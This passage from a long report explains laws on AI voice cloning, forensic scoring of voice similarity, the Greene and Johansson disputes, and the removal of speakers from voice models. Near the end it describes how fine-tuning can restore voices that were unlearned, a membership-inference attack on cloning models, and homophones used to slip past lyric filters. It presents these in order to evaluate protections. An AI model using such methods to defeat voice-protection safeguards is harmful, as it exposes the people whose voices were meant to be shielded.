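The bill's removal system is modeled on copyright law. The person imitated, or a representative, sends an online service a signed notice that identifies the voice and gives the location of the material. The service avoids liability if it removes the material as soon as it feasibly can.

Sites devoted mainly to user uploads, and some music services, would also have to remove later uploads that match the "digital fingerprint" of the reported item. A fingerprint is an identifier computed from the file. The bill mentions cryptographic hashes but lets the service choose another technique. Changing a single bit of a file changes its hash, so trimming half a second of silence or saving the clip at another quality would get a copy past a site that relied on hashes. Acoustic fingerprinting, which matches the sound itself, could catch those copies.

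Neither technique would catch a new sentence in the same cloned voice, because the duty concerns copies of a recording. The person whose voice was cloned would have to find the new clip and send another notice. The bill imposes no general duty to monitor uploads, so sites would not have to compare speakers. The matching rule also excludes tools, so if someone reposted a forbidden voice model after a site had removed it, the person whose voice it copies would have to complain again. Search engines, app stores and cloud storage services that join the system would have to remove only the item or link named in the notice.

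An uploader who disputes a removal would have to sign by hand in front of a notary and accept the jurisdiction of a federal court, while the complainant can sign electronically. The service may then restore the item, but only after at least 14 days, by which time a topical parody may have lost most of its audience. Sending a knowingly false notice would cost the sender at least $25,000, and under the bill a false notice counts as knowing if the sender did not consider the exceptions in good faith. Those exceptions cover news, documentaries, commentary, satire, parody and fleeting uses, but never sexually explicit replicas.

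### Labels in Europe

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate audio to mark the output in a machine-readable form, for example with a watermark. This duty applies whether or not the speech sounds like a real person, and the Act's exemption for free and open-source systems does not cover it.

People who use such a system professionally have to disclose deep fakes. The Act defines these as content that "resembles existing persons", objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. For evidently artistic, satirical or fictional works, the disclosure can take a form that does not spoil the work. The disclosure and marking duties began on August 2, 2026, although providers of systems already on the market had until December 2 to add the marking. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

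Article 50 does not require the imitated person's consent or give that person a claim for damages. A company could comply by correctly labelling an unauthorised clone, but that label would not be a defence under the NO FAKES bill.

In 2025, the Danish government proposed a right closer to the American ones. Its draft amendment to the Copyright Act, planned to take effect on March 31, 2026, would forbid anyone to publish "realistic" digital imitations of a person's voice or appearance without consent until 50 years after that person's death. It makes exceptions for satire, parody and social criticism. The draft targets people who share imitations and has no separate rule for toolmakers.

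### Words for resemblance

None of these texts gives a numerical test.

| Law | Who is protected | Wording on resemblance | Rule for toolmakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELVIS Act | Every individual | "readily identifiable and attributable" | Liable if the tool's main purpose is to imitate a particular person |
| California, section 3344.1 | Dead people whose voice or likeness had commercial value | "readily identifiable" | None specifically |
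| New York contract law | Living performers | "would not be able to readily distinguish" | None |
| NO FAKES (bill) | Everyone, living or dead | "readily identifiable" | Liable for tools designed or marketed to imitate specific people |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | The audience | "resembles existing persons" | Must mark all synthetic audio |
| Danish draft | Everyone | "realistic" | None |

A developer therefore cannot treat a cosine similarity of, say, 0.70 as the legal limit. Whether a voice is "readily identifiable" depends on whether listeners recognize it, and the American texts do not specify which listeners. A regular audience may easily recognize a voice that most of the public does not know, so a court would have to decide whose recognition counts.

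### The dispute over toolmakers

The main argument for suing toolmakers is deterrence. Someone who posts a clone may be anonymous, abroad or unable to pay. One supplier may serve thousands of such people and could check consent before cloning a voice. Record companies strongly support the federal bill, and RIAA's *Senate & House Reintroduce Bill to Combat AI Deepfakes* (2026) lists labour unions and AI developers among other backers. The Council for Innovation Promotion's *Fact Check* (2026) argues that the bill would protect innovation, and points to scammers who clone voices.

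The bill would do less about scams than this suggests. A cloned voice in a phone call to one victim is probably not "available to the public", and the tool clause would not normally cover a general-purpose voice cloner that the scammer used.

Civil liberties groups worry more about lawful speech. *Tell Congress* (Trendacosta, 2026), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, says the bill would add another layer of internet censorship without targeting the real privacy harms. Cruz similarly asked on the Senate floor whether satire from sites like The Onion could break the law. The bill exempts satire, but a platform would have to judge each case, and it faces far more liability for leaving a replica up than for removing a joke. A platform that reasonably but wrongly believes a clip is not a digital replica would owe only actual damages, but the bill offers no such reduction to a platform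 that recognises a replica and wrongly believes it is a parody.

Developers are also concerned about liability for general-purpose tools. Software that can imitate a stranger's voice can also restore the voice of someone with motor neurone disease, and its maker cannot know in advance which use a customer intends. The US Supreme Court accepted a comparable argument in a 1984 copyright case, when it refused to hold Sony liable for selling home video recorders because they had substantial lawful uses.

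The bill's drafters largely accepted the point too, which may help explain why S&P Global (2026) found major technology firms in the coalition behind it. The concession weakens protection for performers, because a company could know that many customers misuse its general-purpose voice cloner and still avoid liability under the tool clause, provided that it neither designed nor marketed the product to imitate specific people and that the product has other substantial commercial uses. The bill would not require the company to ask whether the person in a reference clip had agreed.

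## Measuring how alike two voices are and setting a threshold

The statutes set no numerical limit, but a developer who wants to check clips automatically needs one, and the obvious choice is a threshold on cosine similarity. A score of 0.60 means little unless the developer knows how often two recordings of the same person score that high, how often recordings of different people do, and who those different people were.

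### What moves a score besides the speaker

Scores vary with the recordings as well as with the embedding network. In *Analyzing and Improving Speaker Similarity Assessment for Speech Synthesis*, Carbonneau, van Niekerk and colleagues (2025) tested seven widely used embedding systems on read speech from 42 English speakers, 24 of them non-native. They made two sets of recordings of the same person and measured how well each system could tell the sets apart. Since the speaker never changed, the equal error rate should have been about 50%, the same as guessing. A lower rate means the system was treating one person as two.

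| Difference between the two sets | Equal error rate across the seven systems |
|---|---|
| None (random split) | 50–51% |
| Short recordings against long ones | 30–39% |
| White noise 20 decibels below the speech in one set | 15–38% |
| White noise as loud as the speech in one set | 1–10% |
| Filter that weakens the treble in one set | 1–44% |
| Same filter, then corrected to match the other set | 45–50% |

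The treble filter does not change which speaker a human listener hears, but it made GE2E, an older system, fail almost completely. Correcting the tonal balance fixed the problem. Noise is harder to correct, so a developer who sets a threshold using studio recordings is likely to miss clones in noisy ones.

In *The Voiceprint Fallacy*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) review many other causes of variation. Scores tend to fall when one recording is a conversation and the other is read aloud, when the speaker shouts or whispers in one of them, or when the two were made years apart. A change of language or microphone can also shift scores. The review mentions a system with an equal error rate of 0.39% on a standard benchmark and warns against expecting that figure elsewhere.

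The warning has a precedent. In 1962 Lawrence Kersta of Bell Telephone Laboratories reported that examiners identified speakers correctly 99.65% of the time by visually comparing "voiceprints", printed pictures of the energy in speech. Researchers at Michigan State University later ran 34,996 such comparisons. In the conditions closest to police work, examiners who had to give an answer mistook different speakers for the same person about 6% of the time and failed to match recordings of the same speaker about 13% of the time.

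### From a score to a likelihood ratio

Forensic researchers deal with these problems by asking how much a score favours one explanation over another. They express the answer as a likelihood ratio:

LR = p(score | same speaker) / p(score | different speakers)

The likelihood ratio divides the probability of getting a given similarity score if the two recordings come from the same person by the probability of getting it if they come from different people. A ratio of 1 means the score does not help distinguish between these two cases.

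*Calculation of forensic likelihood ratios* (Morrison, 2016) describes how to convert a score into a likelihood ratio. An examiner collects scores for many pairs of recordings known to come from the same speaker and many pairs known to come from different speakers. The examiner then fits a curve to each set, showing how common each score is, and divides the height of the same-speaker curve at the disputed pair's score by the height of the different-speaker curve at that score. This conversion is a form of calibration. In a well-calibrated system, a ratio of 10 occurs ten times as often for same-speaker pairs as for different-speaker pairs.

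In this invented example, a developer has tested a network on suitable recordings and found that same-speaker and different-speaker scores each follow a bell curve. Same-speaker scores have a mean of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.10, and different-speaker scores have a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.12. A disputed voice then scores 0.56 against a well-known singer.

- If the voice is the singer's, 0.56 is 1.4 standard deviations below the mean, where the height of the curve is 1.50.
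- If the voice is someone else's, 0.56 is 2.58 standard deviations above the mean, where the height is 0.118.
- The likelihood ratio is 1.50 / 0.118, or about 13.

The score is about 13 times as likely if the voice is the singer's as if it is someone else's. Still, about 0.49% of other people, or 490 in every 100,000, would score 0.56 or higher.

The odds in favour of the singer are the ratio multiplied by the odds that applied before anyone computed the score, so a ratio of 13 does not by itself mean odds of 13 to 1. If the voice could equally well have belonged to any of 1,000 people, the odds on the singer started at 1 to 999, and the score improves them only to about 1 to 79. Forensic laboratories in Europe have a scale for putting such ratios into words. According to *Do evaluative statements in facial identification overstate the strength of the evidence?*, its "strong support" category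 typically covers ratios from 10,000 to 1,000,000.

Now suppose the people in the comparison group sound more like the singer, with a mean score of 0.40 instead of 0.25 and the same spread. The height of the second curve at 0.56 rises to 1.37, and the likelihood ratio falls to about 1.1, so the disputed recording's same score now provides almost no evidence. About 9,100 people in every 100,000 from this group would score at least 0.56.

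Much therefore depends on who belongs in the comparison group, which forensic scientists call the relevant population. Brümmer and de Villiers (2014), in *What is the 'relevant population' in Bayesian forensic inference?*, ask whether the prosecution or the defence should choose it, and whether they should do so before anyone processes the evidence. In a dispute over a preset voice, the plaintiff would gain from a group that includes every adult in the country, and the developer from one limited to people with the same accent and profession. The developer probably has the better argument, because if the voice isn't the plaintiff's, it most likely belongs to someone a casting director would have considered for the same job.

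Cosine similarity also ignores how unusual a voice is. Morrison demonstrated the general problem with a simulated population in which each person has one measurable feature. The population average is 0, individuals' averages vary around it with a standard deviation of 2, and repeated samples from one person vary with a standard deviation of 1. If a suspect's average is 0, a sample that matches it exactly has a true likelihood ratio of about 2.2. If the suspect's average is 2, an exact match has a ratio of about 3.3, because fewer other people would have produced that sample. Measuring only similarity would give both matches the same score, and methods based on such scores performed poorly in the simulation.

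A similarity between two voices is weaker evidence that they belong to the same person if many speakers share it. Staff at Bell Laboratories recognized this during the Second World War, when they considered identifying enemy radio operators by voice. Yang and colleagues recount that a classified report from 1944 proposed recording how common each feature of speech was for this reason. In a modern block-list search, one threshold will therefore produce more false alarms for a singer with an ordinary voice than for one with an unusual voice. A developer can reduce the difference by testing each protected person against a separate group of similar speakers.

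The test recordings should also resemble the ones in dispute. A 2019–2020 consensus statement by forensic voice researchers on such testing had 13 authors and 7 other supporters, according to *Validations of an alpha version of the E3 Forensic Speech Science System*. In a properly calibrated system, poor recordings produce weaker evidence. For example, likelihood ratios move closer to 1 as the disputed recording gets shorter, according to a published commentary on firearms evidence that uses voice comparison as its example.

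### Choosing the threshold

The invented figures also show what a developer gives up with each choice. The last column assumes that the 1,000 comparisons are independent, which would not be quite true for real voices.

| Threshold | Clones missed | False alarms against one protected person | Chance that an innocent voice matches someone on a list of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2.3% | 1.9% | over 99.9% |
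| 0.56 | 8.1% | 0.49% | 99% |
| 0.60 | 16% | 0.18% | 83% |
| 0.70 | 50% | 0.009% | 8% |

A similarity threshold of 0.50 seems to work well for protecting one person, but with a list of 1,000 protected people it would block practically everyone. Raising the threshold to 0.70 makes the list usable but lets half of the clones through. An allow-list check avoids this problem because it makes only one comparison.

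The two error rates are equal, at about 2%, when the threshold is just below 0.50. Researchers like this point because it lets them compare systems with a single number, but there is no reason for a service to operate there unless the two mistakes are equally harmful and equally frequent. A more sensible rule is to block a clip when

LR > (odds against a match before the check) × (harm of a false alarm / harm of a miss)

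Suppose that 1 in 100 clips imitates the singer and that a miss does 20 times as much harm as a false alarm. The service should then block clips with a likelihood ratio above 99/20, or about 5, which corresponds to a score of about 0.53. If only 1 clip in 10,000 imitates the singer, the required ratio rises to about 500 and the score to about 0.67. At that threshold, the service would miss 38% of clones. Rare abuse is hard to block without also blocking many innocent people, even with a network with an equal error rate of 2%.

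Clones often score differently from genuine recordings, but these calculations treat their scores as the same. The clones in the ZONOS3-Mini tests scored higher than second recordings of the real speakers, and a poor clone would score lower. A developer who wants to catch clones should therefore collect the first set of scores from clones, preferably made with several models.

### The score in David Greene's complaint

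Greene supports his case against Google with an analysis by an unnamed company that sells voice-recognition software. The analysis gave a "confidence rating" of 53% to 60%, on a scale from -100% to 100%, that Google had used his voice to train the software behind NotebookLM. The company regards anything above 50% as "relatively high" evidence that two samples come from the same speaker.

An exhibit to the complaint shows that the percentages come from four embedding networks the company ran, which gave scores of 0.53, 0.56, 0.60 and 0.61. The scale from -100% to 100% is the range of cosine similarity, so the "confidence" is a raw score with a percent sign, not a probability. Two clearly different voices can also score above zero, as the same exhibit shows with scores of 0.24 and 0.34 for Greene against A Martínez, another NPR host. Oremus therefore misread the scale when he told Washington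 Post readers, in *He spent decades perfecting his voice. Now he says Google stole it*, that a score above zero means the voices are similar.

The company did compare the synthetic host with several other NPR presenters, and the highest score was 0.35. This shows that the networks do not give high scores to every public radio presenter. But the comparison group was very small, and the company chose them because they worked for NPR. Nothing suggests that any of them sounds much like Greene.

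Several other results would be needed before a court could tell what 0.60 is worth:

- Greene's scores against himself, across different programmes and years. If two of his own shows typically score 0.85 against each other, 0.60 looks like a different person. If they score 0.65, it looks much more like him.
- Scores for a large group of male American presenters with similar accents. The important figure is how many of them reach 0.53 against the synthetic host.
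- Scores for the actor whom Google says it hired. If Google's account is true, the actor should be a closer match than Greene.
- Error rates for each network on synthetic speech, with a separate threshold for each. The company applied the same 50% line to all four.

The choice of comparison group could reverse the meaning of the result. With the invented figures used earlier, a score of 0.53 has a likelihood ratio of about 4 when compared with the general group, but only about 0.5 when compared with the group of similar voices. In the second case, the score would count slightly against Greene.

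*People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) used TitaNet, the type of network that gave Greene his score of 0.60, to find the closest-sounding other person for each of 220 volunteers. These pairs also scored 0.6 on average. The comparison is imperfect because the volunteers all read the same sentence, which probably raised their scores. Still, it shows that a person's closest match in a group of only 220 can reach the figure in the complaint.

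*Advancing a paradigm shift in evaluation of forensic evidence* quotes American government science advisers, who wrote that an examiner's claim that two samples are similar is "scientifically meaningless" without appropriate estimates of accuracy.

The company's chief executive went beyond saying the voices were similar and concluded that Google's model "was trained on DAVID GREENE's voice". Even a perfect comparison could not establish this because, as Yang and colleagues point out, a comparison may show that two recordings share properties of a speaker without showing where those properties came from.

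The test also has a selection effect. The company ran it because people had already noticed that the host sounded like Greene, so a fairly high score was likely whether or not Google had used his recordings. That makes the score weak evidence either way. Google's training records, the actor's studio sessions and the casting notes would be much better evidence.

### Sky and Scarlett Johansson

The dispute over OpenAI's Sky voice shows how a larger comparison group can help. Sky was one of five preset voices OpenAI released for ChatGPT in September 2023. According to IT Brew's *Synthetic media expert finds no voice match between Scarlett Johansson’s real voice* (2024), OpenAI said it had worked with casting directors and professional actors to choose the five from more than 400 submissions over five months.

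Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, twice asked Scarlett Johansson to license her voice, and she declined. She said his second request came two days before the company unveiled a new version of its voice assistant in May 2024. On the day of the release, Altman posted only the word "her", the title of a 2013 film in which Johansson voices a computer operating system. Johansson said she was shocked at how "eerily similar" Sky, one of the assistant's voices, sounded to her own, and OpenAI paused the voice.

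OpenAI said it had cast Sky's actress before Altman contacted Johansson and had never meant to imitate Johansson. The Washington Post reported, based on documents, recordings and interviews with people involved in the casting, that OpenAI had hired a different actress and had not cloned Johansson's voice. It remained unknown whether Altman had told the casting team to look for someone like Johansson. OpenAI said Altman had left the casting to Mira Murati, then its chief technology officer. Murati said she had not known what Johansson sounded like until people made the comparison.

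NPR asked a speech laboratory at Arizona State University to compare Scarlett Johansson's voice with Sky, a ChatGPT voice. The researchers, led by computer scientist Visar Berisha, used several AI models to score how similar Sky was to the voices of about 600 professional actresses. NPR's *Voice analysis shows striking similarity between Scarlett Johansson and ChatGPT* (2024) reports that Johansson's voice was closer to Sky than 98% of the others, but that the models often rated Anne Hathaway's and Keri Russell's voices as even closer.

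The laboratory also found that Sky's pitch was slightly higher than Johansson's and its delivery more expressive, even compared with her performance in the film. Johansson's voice was a little breathier. The laboratory's estimates of the vocal tract length that would produce each voice were identical. Berisha concluded that the voices were "similar but likely not identical".

The 98% figure is better evidence than Greene's 60% because it shows how unusual the resemblance is. But about a dozen of the 600 actresses still came closer than Johansson, and any voice would have a dozen actresses in its top 2%, some of them famous. Listeners singled out Johansson partly because of her role in the film, and Altman's post encouraged them to. They might have heard Keri Russell instead if he had posted the title of one of her films.

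Rijul Gupta, who runs the deepfake-detection company DeepMedia, told IT Brew that its software had found no evidence of a match and that OpenAI was very unlikely to have cloned Johansson's voice. This is compatible with the university's result, because Gupta was testing whether the voices came from the same person, while Berisha's team was measuring how alike they were compared with other people's. A hired actress with a similar voice would fit both results. Gupta also conceded that only OpenAI knows whether it used Johansson's voice in training.

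The case is awkward for OpenAI because Altman wanted Johansson's voice and asked for it twice, which neither analysis could address. Under *Midler*, a court would have examined that history along with how alike the voices sound, but nobody has shown that anyone told Sky's actress to imitate Johansson.

### What listeners hear

The laws refer to identification by people, so listening tests could help settle these arguments. Barrington and colleagues ran one of the largest. They cloned the voices of 220 volunteers with a commercial service from ElevenLabs, using two short recordings per person. 304 listeners, who were not told that some clips were synthetic, heard pairs of clips with different words and judged whether the same person was speaking in both.

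Clones usually passed as the person they imitated, though less reliably than real recordings did. The median listener answered "same person" for 100% of pairs of genuine recordings of one speaker, 83.3% of pairs that included a clone, and 11.1% of pairs of genuine recordings of two people with similar voices. About 59% of listeners accepted every genuine same-speaker pair, and 27% accepted every pair that included a clone. Listeners were also more likely to answer "same person" when the clips were longer.

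Another 300 listeners judged whether single clips were real or AI-generated, and they correctly identified 67% of the real clips and 61% of the clones. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) asked 50 people to rate 40 human voices and 40 clones, each made from about four minutes of speech. They found that clones can sound as real as human voices. These results matter for fraud, but they are little guide to how closely a clone resembles a particular person, because a listener may realise at once that a voice is synthetic and still know exactly whose it is.

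Listening studies also have limits for judging preset voices. Participants in the Barrington study compared pairs of clips of speakers they did not know, whereas the people who complained about NotebookLM had listened to Greene for years and thought of him without being prompted. Oremus quotes Mike Pesca, a former NPR colleague, who says he recognised Greene as soon as he heard the host, but other users thought of the technology podcaster Leo Laporte or the comedy podcast *Armchair Expert*. To find out how recognisable a preset is, a researcher would do better to play it to people who know the voice of the person it may resemble, ask whether it reminds them of anyone, and count all the answers, including wrong names and blanks.

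The wording of the question also affects the answers. *VoiceStar* (2025), a paper on a speech-generation model, lists "voice timbre, accent, speaking style, and recording condition" as the main factors for judging speaker similarity in the instructions for one listening test. Timbre is the quality that distinguishes two voices at the same pitch. A clone could therefore earn a better rating by reproducing the room echo in its reference clip, without sounding any more like the person.

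### Where listeners and machines disagree

The similar-sounding pairs in the Barrington study had high machine scores, yet listeners seldom confused them, perhaps because they relied on inflection and accent. Apart from a miscellaneous category, these were the cues listeners mentioned most often when explaining their answers, and the most accurate fifth of listeners mentioned accent more than the least accurate fifth did.

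Embeddings capture little of this. Carbonneau and colleagues tried to predict measurable features of speech from the embeddings alone. They recovered average pitch and several measures of voice quality fairly well, but did much worse with speaking rate, the length of voiced sounds, and variation in pitch and loudness. This is probably because engineers train verification networks only to tell speakers apart. If timbre and pitch are enough for that, the network doesn't have to represent how someone pauses.

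A method called U3D measures rhythm separately. Software divides speech into short units, sorts them into phoneme-like groups such as vowels, stops and silences, and records how long each unit lasts. U3D then calculates how far apart two speakers' durations are for each group and averages the results. Two sets of recordings from one person differed by about 2 on this measure, and random pairs of people by about 22. Even people who spoke at nearly the same speed differed by about 18. Silences contributed most of the difference, so pauses may be quite useful for identifying a speaker. However, all the recordings were of people reading aloud, and a person's rhythm is likely to be less consistent in conversation.

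Yang and colleagues cite experiments with cloned voices in which differences in accent biased listeners' decisions about whether two recordings came from the same person. If a model copies someone's timbre but gives the voice a standard American accent, software may report a match that the person's friends would reject.

How well a machine score follows human judgment depends heavily on the model. Kishi, Yagi and colleagues (2026), in *Do speech foundation models perceive speaker similarity as humans do?*, compared similarity scores from 43 speech and audio models with existing listener ratings. The ratings covered 100 Japanese speakers and 52 women speaking English, and listeners had scored every same-gender pair from -3 (very dissimilar) to +3 (very similar). The models' scores matched the ratings only partly. Scores from WavLM, a general speech model on which many verification systems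 build, matched comparatively well, while those from Qwen3-TTS, which generates speech, matched less well. Training a model further to recognise words made the scores from its later layers match the ratings less closely, presumably because a speech recogniser works better if it disregards differences between speakers.

Most of these models were not designed for speaker verification, so the results don't show how well a commercial verification system would do. They do give developers a reason to test a network against human ratings before relying on it, since a network with a low verification error rate may not rank the similarity of different people's voices as listeners would.

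### What "identifiable" could mean

A developer could turn the word in the statutes into a test in several ways.

| Definition | What it asks | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Legal | Would a judge or jury find the voice readily identifiable as this person's? | The answer comes only after a lawsuit |
| Listeners comparing pairs | How many say that the two clips come from one person? | The question itself suggests a resemblance, and the listeners may be strangers to the speaker |
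| Listeners naming the voice | How many people who know the speaker name them without a hint? | Few suitable listeners exist for a private person |
| Machine | Is the likelihood ratio above a fixed value, for a stated network, type of recording and comparison group? | It largely ignores rhythm, accent and manner |

These tests can give opposite results for the same voice. Suppose an actor with a deeper voice than Greene's copies his pauses, his "uhms" and the way he greets a guest. Regular listeners might immediately name Greene while the cosine similarity stays low, so a machine check would clear a voice that could lead to a successful lawsuit. Someone with Greene's timbre but a strong Scottish accent might get a high score and remind nobody of him, so the check would block an actor who has done nothing wrong.

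The machine test works as well for people who are not famous as for those who are, whereas a panel of strangers could not identify a schoolteacher by voice.

Yang and colleagues argue that no evidence supports the idea that each person has a stable and unique vocal mark, though they note that a US federal statute on identity documents lists a "voice print" alongside the fingerprint as an example of "unique biometric data". If their argument is right, no improvement in embedding networks will produce a score that proves identity by itself, and any machine definition of a voice match will have to include an accepted error rate.

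The most defensible way to check a preset voice is probably to use machine scores to find the public figures it most resembles, then play it to people who know those figures' voices well. The panel needs to be fairly large, because even if none of 60 listeners names the person, the true share who would do so could still be as high as 5%, at 95% confidence. Among a million regular listeners to a radio host, that would be 50,000 people.

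## Removing a person from the training data or the trained model

A developer who knows whose voice a model must not reproduce can act before the model generates any speech. The developer can keep the person's recordings out of the training data, or change the trained model so that it no longer imitates that person, which is called speaker unlearning. Filtering the data does surprisingly little to prevent cloning, although it is the more familiar idea.

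### Filtering recordings before training

The safest starting point is a collection of recordings whose speakers agreed to their use in training. A publisher's licence may not be enough, as the Beijing judgment over audiobook recordings showed. Many recordings also include people who signed nothing, such as interview guests or callers to a radio programme.

Software has to separate the speakers before the developer can check them. This step, called diarisation, divides the audio into turns and groups the turns that seem to come from the same person. When two people talk at once, a separation model can split the audio into two tracks, but discarding the passage is simpler and usually loses little data.

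The developer can then compare each speaker with an opt-out list. OpenAI did something similar with images for GPT-4o. It let people withdraw images from training and used a fingerprint of each one to remove every copy from the data. Someone who opts out of voice training, however, wants the developer to find all recordings of them, including ones they have forgotten, which requires speaker embeddings and a similarity threshold.

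Suppose a presenter who has opted out appears in 2,000 clips of six seconds each. At the threshold of 0.56 from the earlier invented figures, the check misses 8.1% of the clips, which leaves about 16 minutes of the presenter's speech in the data. The developer can remove more of it by averaging the embeddings of all of one speaker's turns in a programme and deleting the whole group if the average matches. The developer can also use a lower threshold than a live service could, because a false alarm removes some training data but doesn't block a customer.

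An opt-out list creates a privacy problem because the developer has to keep an embedding of each person's voice to recognise it in future training data. That embedding may legally count as a voiceprint. A person therefore cannot have a company keep screening new data for their voice without letting it hold some information about that voice.

Finally, the developer can remove names from captions, file names and programme titles, so that typing a presenter's name does not prompt the model to imitate their voice from any recordings the check missed. The developer also needs to remove names from transcripts, because presenters often say their own names on air.

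A model can sometimes imitate a person from a description, without being given their name. *Ghost in the Encoder* (2026), on song generators, mentions anecdotal evidence that lists of tags taken from public metadata can reproduce an artist's stylistic habits. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026) describes users getting past lyric filters with words that sound the same. Speech models may have similar weaknesses, since a detailed description of a well-known presenter's delivery could produce a voice quite like theirs.

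Developers could also disguise voices in the training data instead of removing them. *Multi-speaker Text-to-speech Training with Speaker Anonymized Data* (2024) tested this as a proof of concept by training a model on speech that software had altered to hide who was talking.

### Traces of the training speakers

Filtering helps to the extent that training leaves a trace of each speaker in the model. There is little research on this. According to *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio*, few developers of music models measure memorisation, although independent work on audio generators has found that memorisation increases as the training set shrinks. *Mitigating data replication in text-to-audio generative diffusion models through anti-memorization guidance* (2025) identifies very detailed prompts and repeated training content as two main sources of memorisation. If the same is true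 of voices, a presenter who has opened thousands of programmes with the same words is at more risk than someone recorded once.

The best evidence on speech comes from an attack that works out whose recordings a developer used to train a model. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearing the Whispers*, fine-tuned three open voice-cloning models, CosyVoice2, F5-TTS and XTTS-v2, on some speakers from a group of 50. To test whether a person was among those speakers, they gave the model a clip of the person and its transcript, asked for the same sentence again, and used a speaker verification network to compare the output with the clip. The models copied the voices of the speakers used for fine-tuning more faithfully than those of the other speakers.

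The researchers summarised the results as AUC ("area under the curve"), which here is the chance that a randomly chosen speaker from the training data scores higher than a randomly chosen one outside it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. AUC ranged from 0.84 for XTTS-v2 on one collection of recordings to nearly 1 for the other two models on a collection of British dialects.

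The test worked better with more clips of the person. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of people outside the training data, it identified about 47% of the training speakers from a single clip and about 95% from seven to nine clips.

Cai and colleagues also located the trace within CosyVoice2. The AUC stayed close to 1 when they further trained only the part that turns tokens into sound, but was 0.73 when they further trained only the language model that predicts the tokens. The speaker's identity therefore seems to be stored mainly in the part that produces the sound.

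These findings concern further training on a small group of speakers, and a model trained on millions of hours of speech may retain much less of any one person. The test also needs a model that accepts reference clips, so it could not show whether Google trained NotebookLM's fixed host voice on David Greene's broadcasts. But it could help a person check a company's claim to have removed them from a voice-cloning model. If the company did retrain without their recordings, fewer than ten clips should be enough to show that the person now scores like someone the model was never trained on.

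### Why deletion does not stop cloning

*Speaker Generation* (2021) notes that most neural text-to-speech models of the time could speak only in the voices of people in their training data. Deleting a person's recordings and retraining such a model would have stopped it from reproducing their voice. This doesn't solve the problem for zero-shot cloning, because the user supplies a recording of the person.

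Kim and colleagues found that removing people from the training data barely reduced a model's ability to clone their voices from short clips. They trained VoiceBox on about 50,000 hours of English speech from around 7,000 people, then retrained it from scratch without 10 of them. Given three-second clips of those 10 people, the original model produced clones with a mean similarity of 0.708 to the clips, compared with 0.687 for the retrained model.

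On the same network, two genuine recordings score 0.66 on average if they come from the same person and 0.09 if they come from different people. The effect of deletion, as a share of the distance between a clone and a stranger, was therefore

(0.708 − 0.687) / (0.708 − 0.09) ≈ 3%

This fits King's view that the clip mostly selects from voices the model can already produce. After training on the other 6,990 speakers, the model could produce a range of voices wide enough to include those of the 10 missing speakers.

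Filtering the training data can weaken the link between a person's name and voice, and it can make the model less likely to reproduce a memorised voice when no clip is supplied. Preventing the model from cloning a voice from a clip requires changing how it responds to that clip.

### Training a model to substitute a random voice

The method that Kim and colleagues developed, teacher-guided unlearning, starts with two copies of the trained model. One copy, the teacher, stays fixed, while the other, the student, goes on training. For each forget speaker, a training step works like this:

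1. The teacher generates a sentence from text alone, in a random voice.
2. The student receives the same text and a clip of the forget speaker.
3. The training software adjusts the student so that its output moves towards the teacher's.

The aim is that

student(text, forget speaker's clip) ≈ teacher(text)

About 80% of the training samples come from retained speakers, and on these the student practises ordinary cloning. Training then reduces a combined loss, a measure of how far the student is from both goals:

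loss = 0.2 × (error on retained speakers) + 0.8 × (error on forget speakers)

The random voice matters because anyone could reverse a fixed change, such as a higher pitch. It also gives the student a target. In an experiment that simply pushed the model's output for forget speakers away from what it used to be, the result was closer to noise than to another voice, and a speech recogniser transcribed it with a word error rate (the percentage of words it got wrong) of 47%.

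Teacher-guided unlearning worked much better. The network's similarity score for the 10 forget speakers fell from 0.708 to 0.169, which is within the normal range for strangers, and their word error rate rose only from 2.1% to 2.4%. For people outside the forget list, similarity fell slightly, from 0.649 to 0.631. Ratings from 25 listeners also fell, from 4.44 for the original model's clones to 1.28 for the new model's output, on a five-point scale of similarity to the forget speakers.

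The model also kept most of its ability to clone people who merely sound like a speaker it was made to forget. For clips that scored above 0.40 in similarity to a forgotten speaker, the similarity between clip and clone fell from 0.637 to 0.622. But a score just above 0.40 is well below a typical match, so this doesn't show what would happen to a very close sound-alike.

Kim and colleagues also wanted the substitute voices to vary, because a consistent substitute might help someone trace the original speaker. They proposed a randomness measure called spk-ZRF. For each sentence, it compares the student's output for a forget speaker with a random voice from the teacher. It converts each voice's embedding into a set of probabilities and calculates the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two sets, which is 0 if they are identical and increases as they differ:

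spk-ZRF = 1 − average divergence

A score near 1 is supposed to mean that the student's voices are as random as the teacher's. Unlearning raised the score from 0.846, which the original model got while copying the speakers accurately, to 0.871, so the result is hard to interpret. A model that produced the same average-sounding voice every time could also score well, since an average voice is fairly close to most random ones. Comparing the student's outputs with each other would test variety more directly.

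### Bringing a forgotten voice back

Anyone who downloads an unlearned model can train it further. Kim and colleagues tested this by training their model on 15 minutes of speech from each of the 10 forget speakers. Similarity for those speakers rose to 0.735, slightly above the original figure. The model also lost much of its ability to clone anyone else, with similarity for other people falling to 0.303.

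The researchers argue that this is not true recovery, because the attacker has in effect built a new model for 10 speakers and could have started from other software. The distinction is technically fair, but it does little to help the people whose voices can be reproduced again.

One minute of speech per speaker was not enough to restore the voices. Similarity stayed at 0.162, and the model again became worse at cloning other people. This result is more reassuring for private individuals than for broadcasters, whose recordings are easy to collect by the hour. The attack was also fairly crude, since it trained only on the forget speakers. Mixing in other people's speech might have preserved the model's general cloning ability and made the voices easier to restore.

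A later experiment suggests that an attacker may not need recordings of the person for training. In *Continual Speaker Identity Unlearning with Minimal Interference*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) studied removal requests that arrive one after another. They used teacher-guided unlearning on one person, discarded that person's recordings, and then repeated the process for someone else. The similarity between the generated speech and the first person's voice fell from 0.721 to 0.164 after the first request, but rose to 0.612 after the second.

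Nobody had trained the model on the first person's voice again. Training on retained speakers, meant to preserve cloning in general, had also restored the ability to clone this person. Someone who downloads an unlearned model and adapts it to a new language or accent might therefore undo the protection by accident.

### Requests that arrive one after another

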